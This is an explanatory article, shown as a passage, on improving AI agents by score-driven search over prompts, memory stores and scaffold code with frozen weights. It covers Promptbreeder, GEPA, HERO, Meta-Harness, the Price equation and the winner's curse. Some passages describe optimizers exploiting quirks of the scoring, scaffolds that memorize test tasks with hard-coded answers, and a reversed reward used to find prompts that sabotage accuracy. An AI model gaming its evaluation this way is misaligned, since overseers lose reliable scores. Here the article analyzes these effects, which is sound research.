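# Search over an AI agent's prompts, memory and code, selected by later performance

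## The frozen model, its scaffold and the search loop around it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as repairing software or answering questions from a set of documents. The model is a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The rest of the agent is ordinary text and code: instructions, stored notes, tools, and the program that connects them. Developers can improve an agent by training the model further. They can also leave the weights unchanged and search for better text and code by generating many versions, running each on tasks, and keeping those that score best.

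A *frozen model* is one whose weights stay the same throughout the search. The *scaffold* is everything around the model that shapes its behavior. Many papers and companies call it a "harness".

### What surrounds the model

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer, shows how much of an agent lies outside the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it handles a user's request. Codex first assembles a prompt, the text the model receives as input. The prompt contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools (such as a shell for running commands), a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user's files, the current directory, and finally the request. The model then returns either a finished answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns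 a tool call, Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user.

The model keeps nothing between these calls, so Codex resends the conversation each time. Once the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A different instruction, tool description or shortening rule can therefore change what the agent does many steps later, even though the weights stay the same.

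An agent keeps information between sessions in a *memory store*, which is text or data that the agent writes in one session and the scaffold reads back in a later one. Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a simple one. Anthropic also separates the scaffold from the model, calling Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the model writes notes for itself as it works, about things like build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of these notes at the start of every later session in the same project.

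*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The definition excludes the contents of a single conversation, which vanish when the task ends.

The choice of scaffold strongly affects performance. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard results on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, hand-built scaffolds passed 58.0% to 75.3% of tasks, excluding one higher entry that Lee and colleagues could not reproduce from its public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the range was 13.9% to 35.5%.

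### The search loop

The search wraps a second loop around the agent's own cycle of model calls, and this second one is the *outer loop*. Its steps are much the same from system to system:

1. Start from a seed, usually a scaffold that already works.
2. Have a *proposer*, typically another language model or coding agent, write a new *variant*: one complete candidate version of the prompt, memory store or scaffold.
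3. Run the frozen model inside that variant on a set of tasks.
4. Score the runs, for instance by the share of tasks that pass their tests.
5. Record the variant with its score, and decide whether it stays a candidate.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the variant with the highest score.

*HarnessFlow* (2026) describes almost exactly this procedure, with a budget of N refinement attempts and a final choice by validation score. Systems differ mainly in what they vary. Promptbreeder, for example, varies only prompts, while the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the agent's own code.

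Most systems keep earlier variants, including discarded ones, in an *archive* that the proposer can use to make new ones. In Meta-Harness, the archive is a folder tree with the source code, scores and full logs of every variant that passed a basic check, and the proposer can build on any of them. A typical run evaluates about 60 variants over 20 rounds.

One of these runs, on TerminalBench-2, started from a strong hand-built seed scaffold that scored 64.4%. In the first round, the proposer read the logs and found that fragments of an internal marker were leaking into the text the model saw. Its first variant fixed the leak but also used a new prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself, and the score fell to 58.9%. The second variant kept the new prompt, changed how the agent confirms that it has finished, and scored 57.8%. In the third round, the proposer blamed the shared prompt for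 both losses, reasoning that the cleanup instruction had led the agent to delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept only the code fixes, and got 63.3%. Three more variants also scored below the seed. The seventh, which became the best of the run, left the existing scaffold unchanged and added one step. Before the first model call, the scaffold runs one shell command and puts a summary of the machine's installed languages, tools and files into the prompt.

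Lee and colleagues read this sequence as causal reasoning over past failures, and it does look like that. The proposer's diagnosis may well be right, but the scores alone could not have established it. All four scores are whole multiples of 1/90, which suggests ninety trials per variant. With that many trials, chance alone would typically move a score near 60% by about five points, and the first two losses were 5.6 and 6.7 points.

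### What the loop maximizes

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the objective as follows, with M for the model and H for the scaffold:

J(M, H) = E[ r(τ, x) ], maximized over H with M fixed.

Here x is a task drawn from a distribution, τ is the complete record of one run of the agent on that task, and r is the score of that run. E is the average over both tasks and runs, since the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. J is the average score the agent would get if it were tested indefinitely.

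The loop can't compute J exactly, so it uses the mean score on a finite set of tasks as an estimate, often with one run per task. With 256 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about three percentage points. Picking the highest of many such estimates favors lucky variants as well as good ones, so the winning score tends to overstate the winner's true J. The usual remedy is a final test on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in proposing or selecting the variant.

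J also measures only average success, which a scaffold can raise by helping the agent solve more tasks or solve the same tasks more reliably. Kim and colleagues ran every variant from one search on 300 questions, 128 times each. The variant with the highest average success was not the one that solved the most questions at least once.

### How this differs from gradient training

In ordinary training, the gradient shows how the objective would respond to a small change in each weight, and the training program moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. A prompt or a program has no gradient, because a word or a line of code can't be changed by an infinitely small amount. The outer loop can still optimize them by scoring a set of candidates against an objective and moving toward those with higher scores.

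*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a model's weights and searching over its scaffold, using both to raise the same objective, J(θ, h). In the weight phase, the model attempts each training problem eight times, and gradient steps make the successful runs more likely. In the scaffold phase, the weights are fixed while a coding agent writes new scaffolds, tests each on 256 problems, and passes on the best one. On question answering with a search tool, scaffold search alone matched the best accuracy of weight training with far fewer runs, but on mathematics it achieved almost nothing until after a small weight update. Alternating the two beat either one alone by 7.67 to 24.38 percentage points across three domains. The models were small, with two and four billion weights, and the balance between the methods could differ for larger ones.

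The practical differences concern what a change looks like once somebody has made it.

| | Gradient training | Search over the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Numerical weights, usually very many at once | Prompts, notes, tool definitions, program code |
| Where the change is stored | In the weights of the model | In text and code files outside the model |
| Who can read it | Nobody directly; researchers have to infer it from behavior or by analyzing the network | Anyone with access to the files who can read the text or code |
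| How to undo it | Restore a saved copy of the weights, or train again | Restore the old file, or edit out the change |

Ren and colleagues add that weight training changes how the model acts within a fixed set of observations and actions, while a new tool or retrieval rule changes the set itself. The model then faces a different decision problem.

Scaffolds have the advantage of being easier to read than weights. Lee and colleagues point out that when a scaffold has memorized its test tasks, the hard-coded answers are visible in the code, whereas the same fault in weights is not. But reading a change doesn't always reveal its effect. The cleanup instruction in the run above was in plain English, and its damage showed up only when the agent ran.

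A bare score also carries far less information than a gradient, so the proposer has to make up the difference by reading records of earlier runs. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of this reading on a text-classification problem. The median accuracy of the proposed variants was 34.6% when the proposer saw earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had access to the full logs. A proposer that reads the logs is not mutating code blindly, although selection still depends only on the score.

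### Storing, revising and selecting

Many agents accumulate notes or improve their own drafts without this kind of search. Claude Code, for example, saves a note to memory when the model predicts that the information will be useful in a future conversation. The decision to save the note doesn't use any measurement of later sessions.

Revision within a task can look even more like the outer loop, because it also produces successive versions and uses feedback. A coding agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the failure and writes a better patch, perhaps ten times. This improves the patch but not the agent, which begins the next task exactly as it began this one. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and classes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, with those that improve solutions rather than the agent. AlphaEvolve selects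 among many candidate programs by score, but the programs are solutions to a problem, not parts of the agent.

Selection by later results requires that a change to the agent persists, that the agent then runs with the change in place, and that the score of those later runs determines whether the change is kept or copied. This is narrower than the definition in Zhou and colleagues' survey, which requires that retained updates improve later performance in a fair comparison with the agent before the update. A system that keeps every note it writes could meet the survey's definition if the notes happen to help, but they may not. The survey cites CTIM-Rover, which added memories from past tasks to an existing repair agent and did no better than the agent without them, probably because irrelevant memories interfered.

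The distinction matters for side effects as much as for gains. When later scores determine what is kept in a prompt or memory store, its contents drift toward whatever raises those scores, whether or not anyone intended it. This pressure is absent when an agent stores notes without selecting them by score.

### From proof to test scores

The idea of a program that rewrites itself and accepts only improvements is much older than language models. Its strictest form is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for code that would rewrite the machine, along with a proof that running this code now leads to higher expected future reward than leaving the machine as it is. The machine carries out the rewrite only when it has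 found such a proof. The rewrite may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

A machine left as it is would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. From this, Schmidhuber derives a theorem that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms, its resource limits and its initial way of searching for proofs.

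The axioms must describe the hardware, the initial program, the reward, and whatever anyone knows about the environment. The machine must also ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements cannot be proved from the axioms even with unlimited computing power, and a machine with a realistic computing budget would miss many more. An agent built on a language model cannot currently meet the proof requirement. Nobody has axioms from which it follows that a reworded prompt will fix more software bugs, so people test the prompt by running the agent with it.

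Accepting changes based on measured results is an older idea than requiring a proof. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm. According to Ren and colleagues, it backtracked to undo a learner's changes to itself, keeping only those associated with a long-term acceleration in reward. Recent systems have returned to measured results. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps the older machine's name but replaces the proof with benchmark scores. This makes self-modification practical but gives up the guarantee. Schmidhuber's proof had to cover the machine's whole future, including the consequences of later rewrites, whereas a score covers only the tasks and time period tested.

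Work in this area has expanded quickly. Zhou and colleagues catalogued 108 methods by which coding agents update themselves from experience. Two date from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, with the third quarter of 2026 still incomplete. Of the 75 methods from 2026, 69 mainly change something other than the model's weights, compared with 17 of the 25 from 2025. Of those 69, 37 change memory, skills, tools or context, and 32 change the control code, the workflow or the way several agents work together. The catalogue is curated and covers only coding, so it can't be used to estimate growth across the whole field. It also includes methods that store experience without scoring it later, so the number of methods that select changes by later performance is smaller than these totals.

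## How selection improves prompts without gradients

A prompt is the simplest thing to search over because it is a single piece of text that the outer loop can swap without changing any code. Suppose a developer has ten prompts for answering arithmetic questions. The loop runs the frozen model with each prompt on a batch of questions, discards the five prompts with the lowest scores and makes two copies of each of the other five. A language model then rewords the copies for the next round. If prompts with some property tend to score higher, the loop copies them more often, and the property becomes more common without anyone having to work out why those prompts scored well.

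A trait is under *optimization pressure by selection* when variants that have more of it tend to leave more descendants. The trait can be anything measurable in a prompt or in the behavior it produces, such as accuracy, length, or whether the prompt tells the model to check its answer. Selection can favor a trait that doesn't itself raise the score. In the Meta-Harness run on TerminalBench-2, one variant introduced both a bug fix and a harmful cleanup instruction. If the fix had raised the score more than the instruction lowered it, selection would have spread both.

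### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in the average of any trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in one variant, w is the variant's fitness (for a prompt, the number of descendants it leaves), and Δz is the average value among its descendants minus its own value. A bar and E both denote an average over the population. The covariance, Cov, is positive when variants with a high z leave more descendants than the rest.

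To derive the equation, let q be a variant's share of the old population, and let q′ = q·w/w̄ be the share of the new population that descends from it. If z′ is the average trait value among those descendants, the mean changes by Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z gives Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z), the two terms of the equation.

In a search over prompts, the *selection term*, Cov(w, z)/w̄, measures how much the mean of z changes because the search copies some prompts more than others. The *editing term*, E(w Δz)/w̄, measures how much the mean changes because the proposer rewrites the copies.

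In the earlier example of ten arithmetic prompts, let z be 1 if a prompt includes an instruction to check the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Four of the ten include the instruction, so the mean of z is 0.4. Three of the five surviving prompts include it, and each survivor leaves two copies, so six of the ten copies have it. The selection term is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The proposer then rewords the copies, dropping the instruction from one and adding it to three that lacked it, so the editing term is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. The mean rises to 0.8, with half of the increase coming from selection and half from the proposer.

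The Price equation holds for any population, so some critics, including Nowak and van Veelen, dismiss it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but answers that an identity can still be useful if it separates things that are easy to confuse. The equation can't by itself predict where a population will be after many rounds, because that depends on assumptions about fitness and editing that it leaves open. It therefore gives no reason to expect a particular prompt-search loop to work, but it can be used to attribute past changes to selection or to the proposer.

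The connection with gradient training appears when the covariance itself is split. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025), it becomes a slope multiplied by a variance:

Cov(w, z) = β · Var(z)

The slope β comes from regressing fitness on the trait across the variants. As the variants cluster more tightly around their mean, β converges to the gradient of performance. Scoring a population of variants therefore gives a rough estimate of the direction in which performance rises, with no need to compute a derivative. Frank uses this to write natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, as cases of one formula. The parallel applies to measurable traits of prompts but not to their wording, which has no gradient.

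The product form also shows that selection needs variation. If all ten prompts have the same value of a trait, Var(z) is zero and selection cannot change that trait, however large the slope. With several traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, and selection on one trait also changes the traits correlated with it, as selection on the bug fix could have affected the cleanup instruction.

### The luck in a winning score

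Selection relies on measured scores, which are partly luck. Suppose the true quality of ten variants has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. One run of 89 tasks at a 70% pass rate has roughly this much noise, since √(0.7 × 0.3/89) is 4.9 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured score is on average about 8.3 points above that of the average variant.

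Most of that lead is noise. True differences account for 4/29 of the variance in the scores, or about 14%, and on average the same fraction of the winner's lead is real, which is about 1.1 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this calculation for agents and equates it with the breeder's equation, R = h²S, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' superiority their offspring will inherit. Here S is the measured lead, h² is the share of score variance due to true differences, and R is the true lead.

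The same formula shows how to allocate a fixed testing budget. The figures below assume that quality is normally distributed and that errors are independent between runs.

| Variants | Runs of each variant | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 1 | 13.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 10 | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |

Testing a hundred prompt variants once each takes as many runs as testing ten variants ten times each, but it selects a worse prompt with a higher measured score.

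If the loop copies only the winner, the selection term for true quality equals the winner's true lead, 1.1 points. The editing term can easily cancel this gain. If the proposer's rewording lowers quality by one point on average, the population gains only 0.1 points in that round, even though the winner leads by 8.3 on the scoreboard. Frank describes the same balance in biology in an earlier article, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), where selection often improves a trait while transmission from parent to offspring degrades it.

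Many loops propose one edit at a time and accept it if it scores higher than the current prompt. This filters out most harmful edits, but the harmful ones that get through look much better than they are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers an edit whose true harm equals the standard deviation of the noise. The loop accepts such an edit about 16% of the time, and the average error in those cases is 1.53 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the accepted edit appears to gain 2.6 points on average but actually loses 5.

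Selection can still work under these conditions because small true advantages add up over many rounds. But it needs many evaluations or a proposer whose edits are better than random.

### Promptbreeder

Early systems relied on many evaluations. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is the clearest example because it closely follows a textbook genetic algorithm, with a language model making the mutations.

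The population has 50 members. Each contains two *task prompts*, which the model receives one after the other when it answers a question, and one *mutation prompt*, which is an instruction for rewriting task prompts. A mutation prompt might ask the model to explain an instruction as if to a child. To produce a new task prompt, the system joins the mutation prompt M to the old task prompt P and passes both to the model:

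P′ = LLM(M + P)

It rewrites mutation prompts in the same way, using a fixed instruction H to summarize and improve them:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

A member's fitness is its accuracy on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set. In each binary tournament, the system compares the fitness of two members and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Mutation prompts are not scored directly, so they spread only when the task prompts paired with them win tournaments.

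Each mutation uses one of nine operators, chosen at random, which fall into five classes:

- Direct mutation writes a new task prompt, either from the description of the problem alone or by applying the mutation prompt to the old task prompt.
- Estimation-of-distribution mutation shows the model a list of prompts and asks it to continue the list. The list may hold the current population or the past champions of one *lineage*, the chain of ancestors from which a variant descends.
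- Hypermutation first changes the mutation prompt and then applies the new version to the task prompt.
- Lamarckian mutation gives the model a correct worked answer and asks what instruction could have led to it.
- Crossover and shuffling swap in a task prompt from another member or change the worked examples that accompany the prompts.

The operators make little use of scores. In preliminary experiments, Fernando and colleagues found that the model did not understand fitness values listed next to the prompts and tended to copy entries from the list. One operator therefore sorts the prompts from worst to best but tells the model they run from best to worst. This false label kept the model's suggestions from being too similar to the last entry and made them more varied.

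On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the share of mutated copies that scored higher than their parent ranged from 6.3% for Lamarckian mutation to 42% for one kind of hypermutation. With noisy scores, a rewording that made no difference would outscore its parent nearly half the time, or somewhat less often if the parent had scored well through luck. The typical edit was therefore probably neutral or harmful, and the improvement came from selection.

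Promptbreeder's benchmark results are dated, since they come from PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model, on questions that were hard for models of that generation. Without worked examples in the prompt, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, against 60.5% for Plan-and-Solve, a hand-designed prompt. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it reached 62.2%, against 45.7% for the best other method on the same model. It also wrote a long pair of prompts for detecting hate speech that scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line instruction. For the benchmark comparisons, Fernando and colleagues tested the fittest member of a whole run on separate questions, so lucky scores during selection do not inflate those figures.

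OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) and EvoPrompt also appeared at about the same time. OPRO generates variants with a single elaborate mutation prompt and scores them on a small fixed set of problems. This search produced the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on GSM8K. EvoPrompt starts from a population of hand-written prompts and applies fixed instructions for mutation and crossover, including one that builds on the difference between two parent prompts.

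Some of Promptbreeder's winning prompts make no sense as instructions. The best one for GSM8K without examples was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a quotation mark. For a set of addition and subtraction problems, one of the two winning prompts was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." Prompts were selected for how well the model answered with them, whether or not a person would find them sensible. When the system also evolved worked examples, the task prompts often drifted further from sensible instructions, in one case into a pair of dates. Fernando and colleagues explain that the examples had come to determine most of the fitness. In the Price equation, the covariance between the wording and fitness had fallen close to zero, so changes in the wording came almost entirely from the editing term.

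The Promptbreeder paper calls its method self-referential because the method improves its own way of producing variants. The paper also notes that the method never invents new ways of evaluating those variants, because the fitness function comes from outside and stays fixed. It gives a reason to value this limit, which is that a model fed only its own output tends to diverge or get stuck repeating itself. The outside score keeps the search tied to the task, but any flaw in the score lasts for the whole run, and the prompts adapt to it.

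This kind of search takes a lot of computation. An experiment typically took 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations of 100 questions each, or 100,000 to 200,000 answered questions in total.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps the evolutionary loop but gives the proposer much more information. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *GEPA* that a run of a language-model system leaves a readable record, which includes the instructions, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. Scoring often produces text as well, such as a compiler's error message, before everything is reduced to a single number. A proposer can use all this text to work out what went wrong.

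GEPA works on systems with one or more prompts, for instance one prompt for writing a search query and another for summarizing the documents found. It divides the training data into a feedback set, from which the proposer learns, and a validation set, which serves only for scoring. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Choose one of the parent's prompts to change, taking them in turn.
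3. Run the parent on three tasks from the feedback set, and collect the records, the scores and any text from the evaluation.
4. Give all this to a language model, which identifies what the prompt got wrong and writes a new version.
5. Run the new variant on the same three tasks. If its score is no higher, discard it.
6. If the score is higher, run the variant on the whole validation set and add it to the archive.

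GEPA tests each new variant on three tasks before running it on the validation set. Three tasks are a very weak test, and many variants probably pass by luck. A bad variant that passes wastes a validation run, but it does not erase a good prompt, because it joins its parent in the archive instead of replacing it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the variant with the highest average on the validation set.

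A system that answers questions using several documents provides an example of what the reflection step can produce. The prompt for its second search query began as a one-sentence instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first document. After the search over prompts, it included an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, so the second should look for what is still missing and not paraphrase the question. It also included an example in which the summary describes one small parish but the question concerns the population of the whole region. A person could have written this advice after studying the system's failures, and the proposer had similar information, because it received evaluation text listing the relevant documents that the system had failed to retrieve.

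#### Choosing parents from a Pareto front

A search that always edits the highest-scoring variant tends to get stuck refining one good approach and never develops the others. GEPA avoids this by collecting, for each validation task, the variants with the highest score so far. It then removes any variant that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The remaining variants form the Pareto front. GEPA picks the next variant to edit at random from this front, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each variant holds or shares the top score.

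Suppose there are three tasks. Variant A solves the first two, B solves only the third, and C solves only the first. GEPA drops C because A solves the same task and one more. A has the top score on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA chooses A as the next parent with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. A rule that selected the variant with the highest average score would choose A every time and lose whatever in B's prompt solves the third task.

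Agrawal and colleagues tested Pareto selection on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, keeping the rest of the system the same. It raised the average score by 12.44 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.05 points for always editing the best variant and 5.11 for keeping a pool of the top four. The choice of which variant to edit therefore accounted for about half of the gain, which is consistent with the point that selection can't improve prompts once the variants are all alike. One weakness of the Pareto front is that, with one run per task, a single lucky success on a hard task can keep a mediocre variant in it.

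GEPA can also merge two variants descended from the same ancestor, taking the better version of each prompt. Merging raised the average score slightly with GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, and lowered it with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to when merging took place and how much of the budget it used.

#### The comparison with reinforcement learning

The main comparison is with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, in this case twelve, and adjusts its weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely. One *rollout* is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. GRPO had a fixed 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B:

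| Benchmark | Starting prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
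| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored about six points higher on average with roughly a sixth of the rollouts. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, which only ranks the variants. The proposer had learned from between 79 and 737 rollouts by the time GEPA reached its best prompts.

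The advantage varies widely between tasks. It is largest on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to write search queries and the evaluation text lists the documents still missing. The margins on IFBench and LiveBench-Math are too small to be reliable, given test sets of 294 and about 120 questions. GRPO's lead on AIME-2025 is also uncertain because it rests on thirty problems, though good instructions would probably help least in mathematics, where there is no hidden convention for a prompt to explain.

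GRPO learned from scores alone, while GEPA also learned from text about what had failed. The result therefore doesn't show that selection beats gradients when both have the same evidence. But the text alone doesn't explain the result either. In tests with GPT-4.1 Mini, Agrawal and colleagues gave the same feedback to two other prompt optimizers, Trace and TextGrad, which gained 3.27 and 6.11 points over the starting prompts, compared with 12.19 for GEPA.

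GRPO might have done better with a different setup. The main experiments trained a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model fixed, which is a common way to save computing power. The researchers also tried only a few settings by hand. The gap was similar when they trained all the weights, but they tested this on only one benchmark. Qwen3 8B is a small model, and larger models may respond differently to both training and long instructions.

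Later studies with stronger models confirm that GEPA improves prompts, but by smaller amounts. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) ran GEPA with GPT-5 three times on each of four benchmarks for writing database queries and Python code. GEPA improved on the starting prompt by between 2.2 and 7.4 points. On BIRD-SQL, a benchmark of database questions, the edits that GEPA accepted broke about two previously solved tasks for every three failures they fixed.

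Researchers have also begun to reduce the computation used for validation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes successors to GEPA that run the full validation set 20 times instead of GEPA's 30. Between them, these successors lead on seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark.

### Blind mutation and proposers that read the logs

In Promptbreeder, most operators rewrite a prompt without any information about how it failed. On average, these edits barely change the prompt's quality or make it worse, so the loop has to generate many variants and discard most of them after testing. In GEPA, the model that proposes edits is shown the failures first, so its edits can improve prompts on average even before selection. This is probably the main reason a few thousand rollouts can do what used to take more than a hundred thousand, although models have also become much better since 2023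 at proposing edits and following long instructions.

Lu and colleagues measured how much their optimizer, HERO, gains from showing the proposer examples of programs that worked and programs that failed, along with the results of running them. On BIRD-SQL, the resulting prompt scored 63.55%. Without the examples, the score was 59.15%, no better than the starting prompt's 59.39%, although the loop still tested every edit before accepting it. On BigCodeBench, a Python benchmark, removing the examples lowered the score from about 52.5% to 50.1%, still roughly two points above the starting prompt. Selection alone therefore produced no gain on BIRD-SQL and a little under half of the gain on BigCodeBench. The logs had a similar effect in the Meta-Harness experiment on text classification.

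Both successes and failures are useful to the proposer. When HERO's proposer received only failed programs, the ratio of fixes to breakages fell from 2.23 to 1.91, presumably because the proposer no longer had examples of what to leave unchanged. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) pairs a failed run with an earlier success on the same task, so the proposer can compare the two instead of guessing why the run failed.

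HERO also accounts for luck in the scores. It runs the old and new prompts on the same tasks and counts the differences, so task difficulty largely cancels out. It runs more tests on candidates whose results are still uncertain, and accepts an edit only if the gain exceeds a set margin. Where there is enough data, it uses separate sets of tasks for proposing edits, accepting them and choosing the final prompt.

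A proposer that reads the evaluation can learn about the scoring as well as the task. On PUPA, GEPA's proposer receives text that breaks the score down into the quality of the answer and the amount of private data leaked. It can use that breakdown to predict what will raise the score and write it into the prompt. This means it can try to exploit a quirk of the scoring on its first attempt, whereas a blind mutation that exploits the quirk has to arise by chance and then survive the tests. A small number of rounds is therefore not evidence that the optimization pressure was weak.

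The score determines which prompts selection favors. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing the sign of GEPA's reward, leaving reflection and selection unchanged, so that it searched for prompts that made a model fail. The prompts had to keep all the information needed for the task and could not contradict it. With GPT-5 Mini on the AIME-2025 problems, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The prompt responsible was an ordinary instruction mixed with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. Given this prompt, the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

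An informed proposer also makes it harder to tell why a trait has spread. GEPA instructs its proposer to record all the niche facts about the task that it can find. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a prompt that GEPA optimized grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly by adding lessons tied to individual tasks, which is a sign of overfitting to the search tasks. Longer prompts may have won because they scored better. The proposer may also have lengthened every prompt because of its instructions, in which case the growth came from editing rather than selection and would have happened under any score. Running the same proposer with the scores shuffled among the variants could separate these explanations. Growth that continued under shuffled scores would come from the proposer, and any additional growth under the real scores would come from optimizing for them.

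## When a memory store is under selection

A memory store changes while the agent works, whereas a prompt stays the same until the outer loop replaces it. Even without selection by later performance, the agent adds notes, and others disappear when the store is full, when two notes overlap, or when a model judges a note out of date.

A memory store is *under selection* when all of the following hold:

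1. Its contents, or the rules for writing and reading them, vary between copies of the agent or over time.
2. This variation changes the scores of later runs.
3. Those scores affect what persists, meaning which notes or rules later runs still use.

Developers can check the second condition by running the agent with and without the variation. They can check the third by shuffling the scores, as with prompts, and seeing whether the system still keeps mostly the same notes.

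### Hard cases

An agent might save every conversation and reread the whole log each time. Its log differs from user to user, and an old remark can change how well a later task goes, but the log is not under selection because no score determines what stays in it. Logs come under selection if a developer runs twenty copies of the agent and duplicates the most successful one together with its log. Each agent still saves everything, but whole logs now spread or disappear according to results.

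A rule that deletes notes after thirty days selects them by age, not by later performance. It deletes good and bad notes of the same age alike, so it can't favor notes that work. The Price equation would still show a selection term if, for example, older notes tend to be longer and deleting them shortens the average note. If a developer tries limits of 10, 30 and 90 days and keeps the one with the best results, performance selects the limit but not the individual notes.

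A rule that deletes a note because tasks that used it failed meets the test for selection, provided the notes affect the results. A deleted note may not have caused the failures, but notes that do cause failures will tend to disappear faster than notes that don't, so their share of the store will shrink.

That rule differs from one that saves a note only when the run that produced it succeeded. The note can't have influenced that run's score, because the score came before the note existed. Such a filter may still collect better notes on average, but it doesn't measure whether they help later. Selection can still happen indirectly if the successful run read older notes and repeated their advice in the new one, because its success then helped that advice spread.

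*EvoDisco* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. It stores an agent's memory as a network of linked notes, and a small neural network chooses how to reorganize them, for instance by merging related notes or splitting an overloaded one. After each edit, the system measures how strongly earlier queries activate the stored notes and subtracts a penalty for added complexity. It keeps the edit even if the score is negative, so the score does not select edits. The score does train the neural network that chooses future edits, but it measures how easily the agent can retrieve notes, not whether the notes help. Task results enter mainly as inputs to the neural network and as a trigger, since a drop in recent performance can prompt a new edit.

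A memory can also improve an agent without being selected by later score. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent received three notes per task, chosen by their similarity to its plan for the task. The notes came from other benchmarks, and no later score affected which ones stayed in the pool. With GPT-5-mini, the average success rate across six coding benchmarks, allowing three attempts per task, rose from 52.3% to 56.0%. The more informative baseline for testing selection is therefore an agent whose memory isn't selected by score, because a gain over an agent with no memory could come from the memory alone.

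### Selecting single notes

ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, records results separately for each note. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, keep an agent's lessons as a list of bullet points called a playbook. Each bullet has an identifier and two counters, one for the times it helped and one for the times it did harm. The same language model then plays three roles:

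- The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt.
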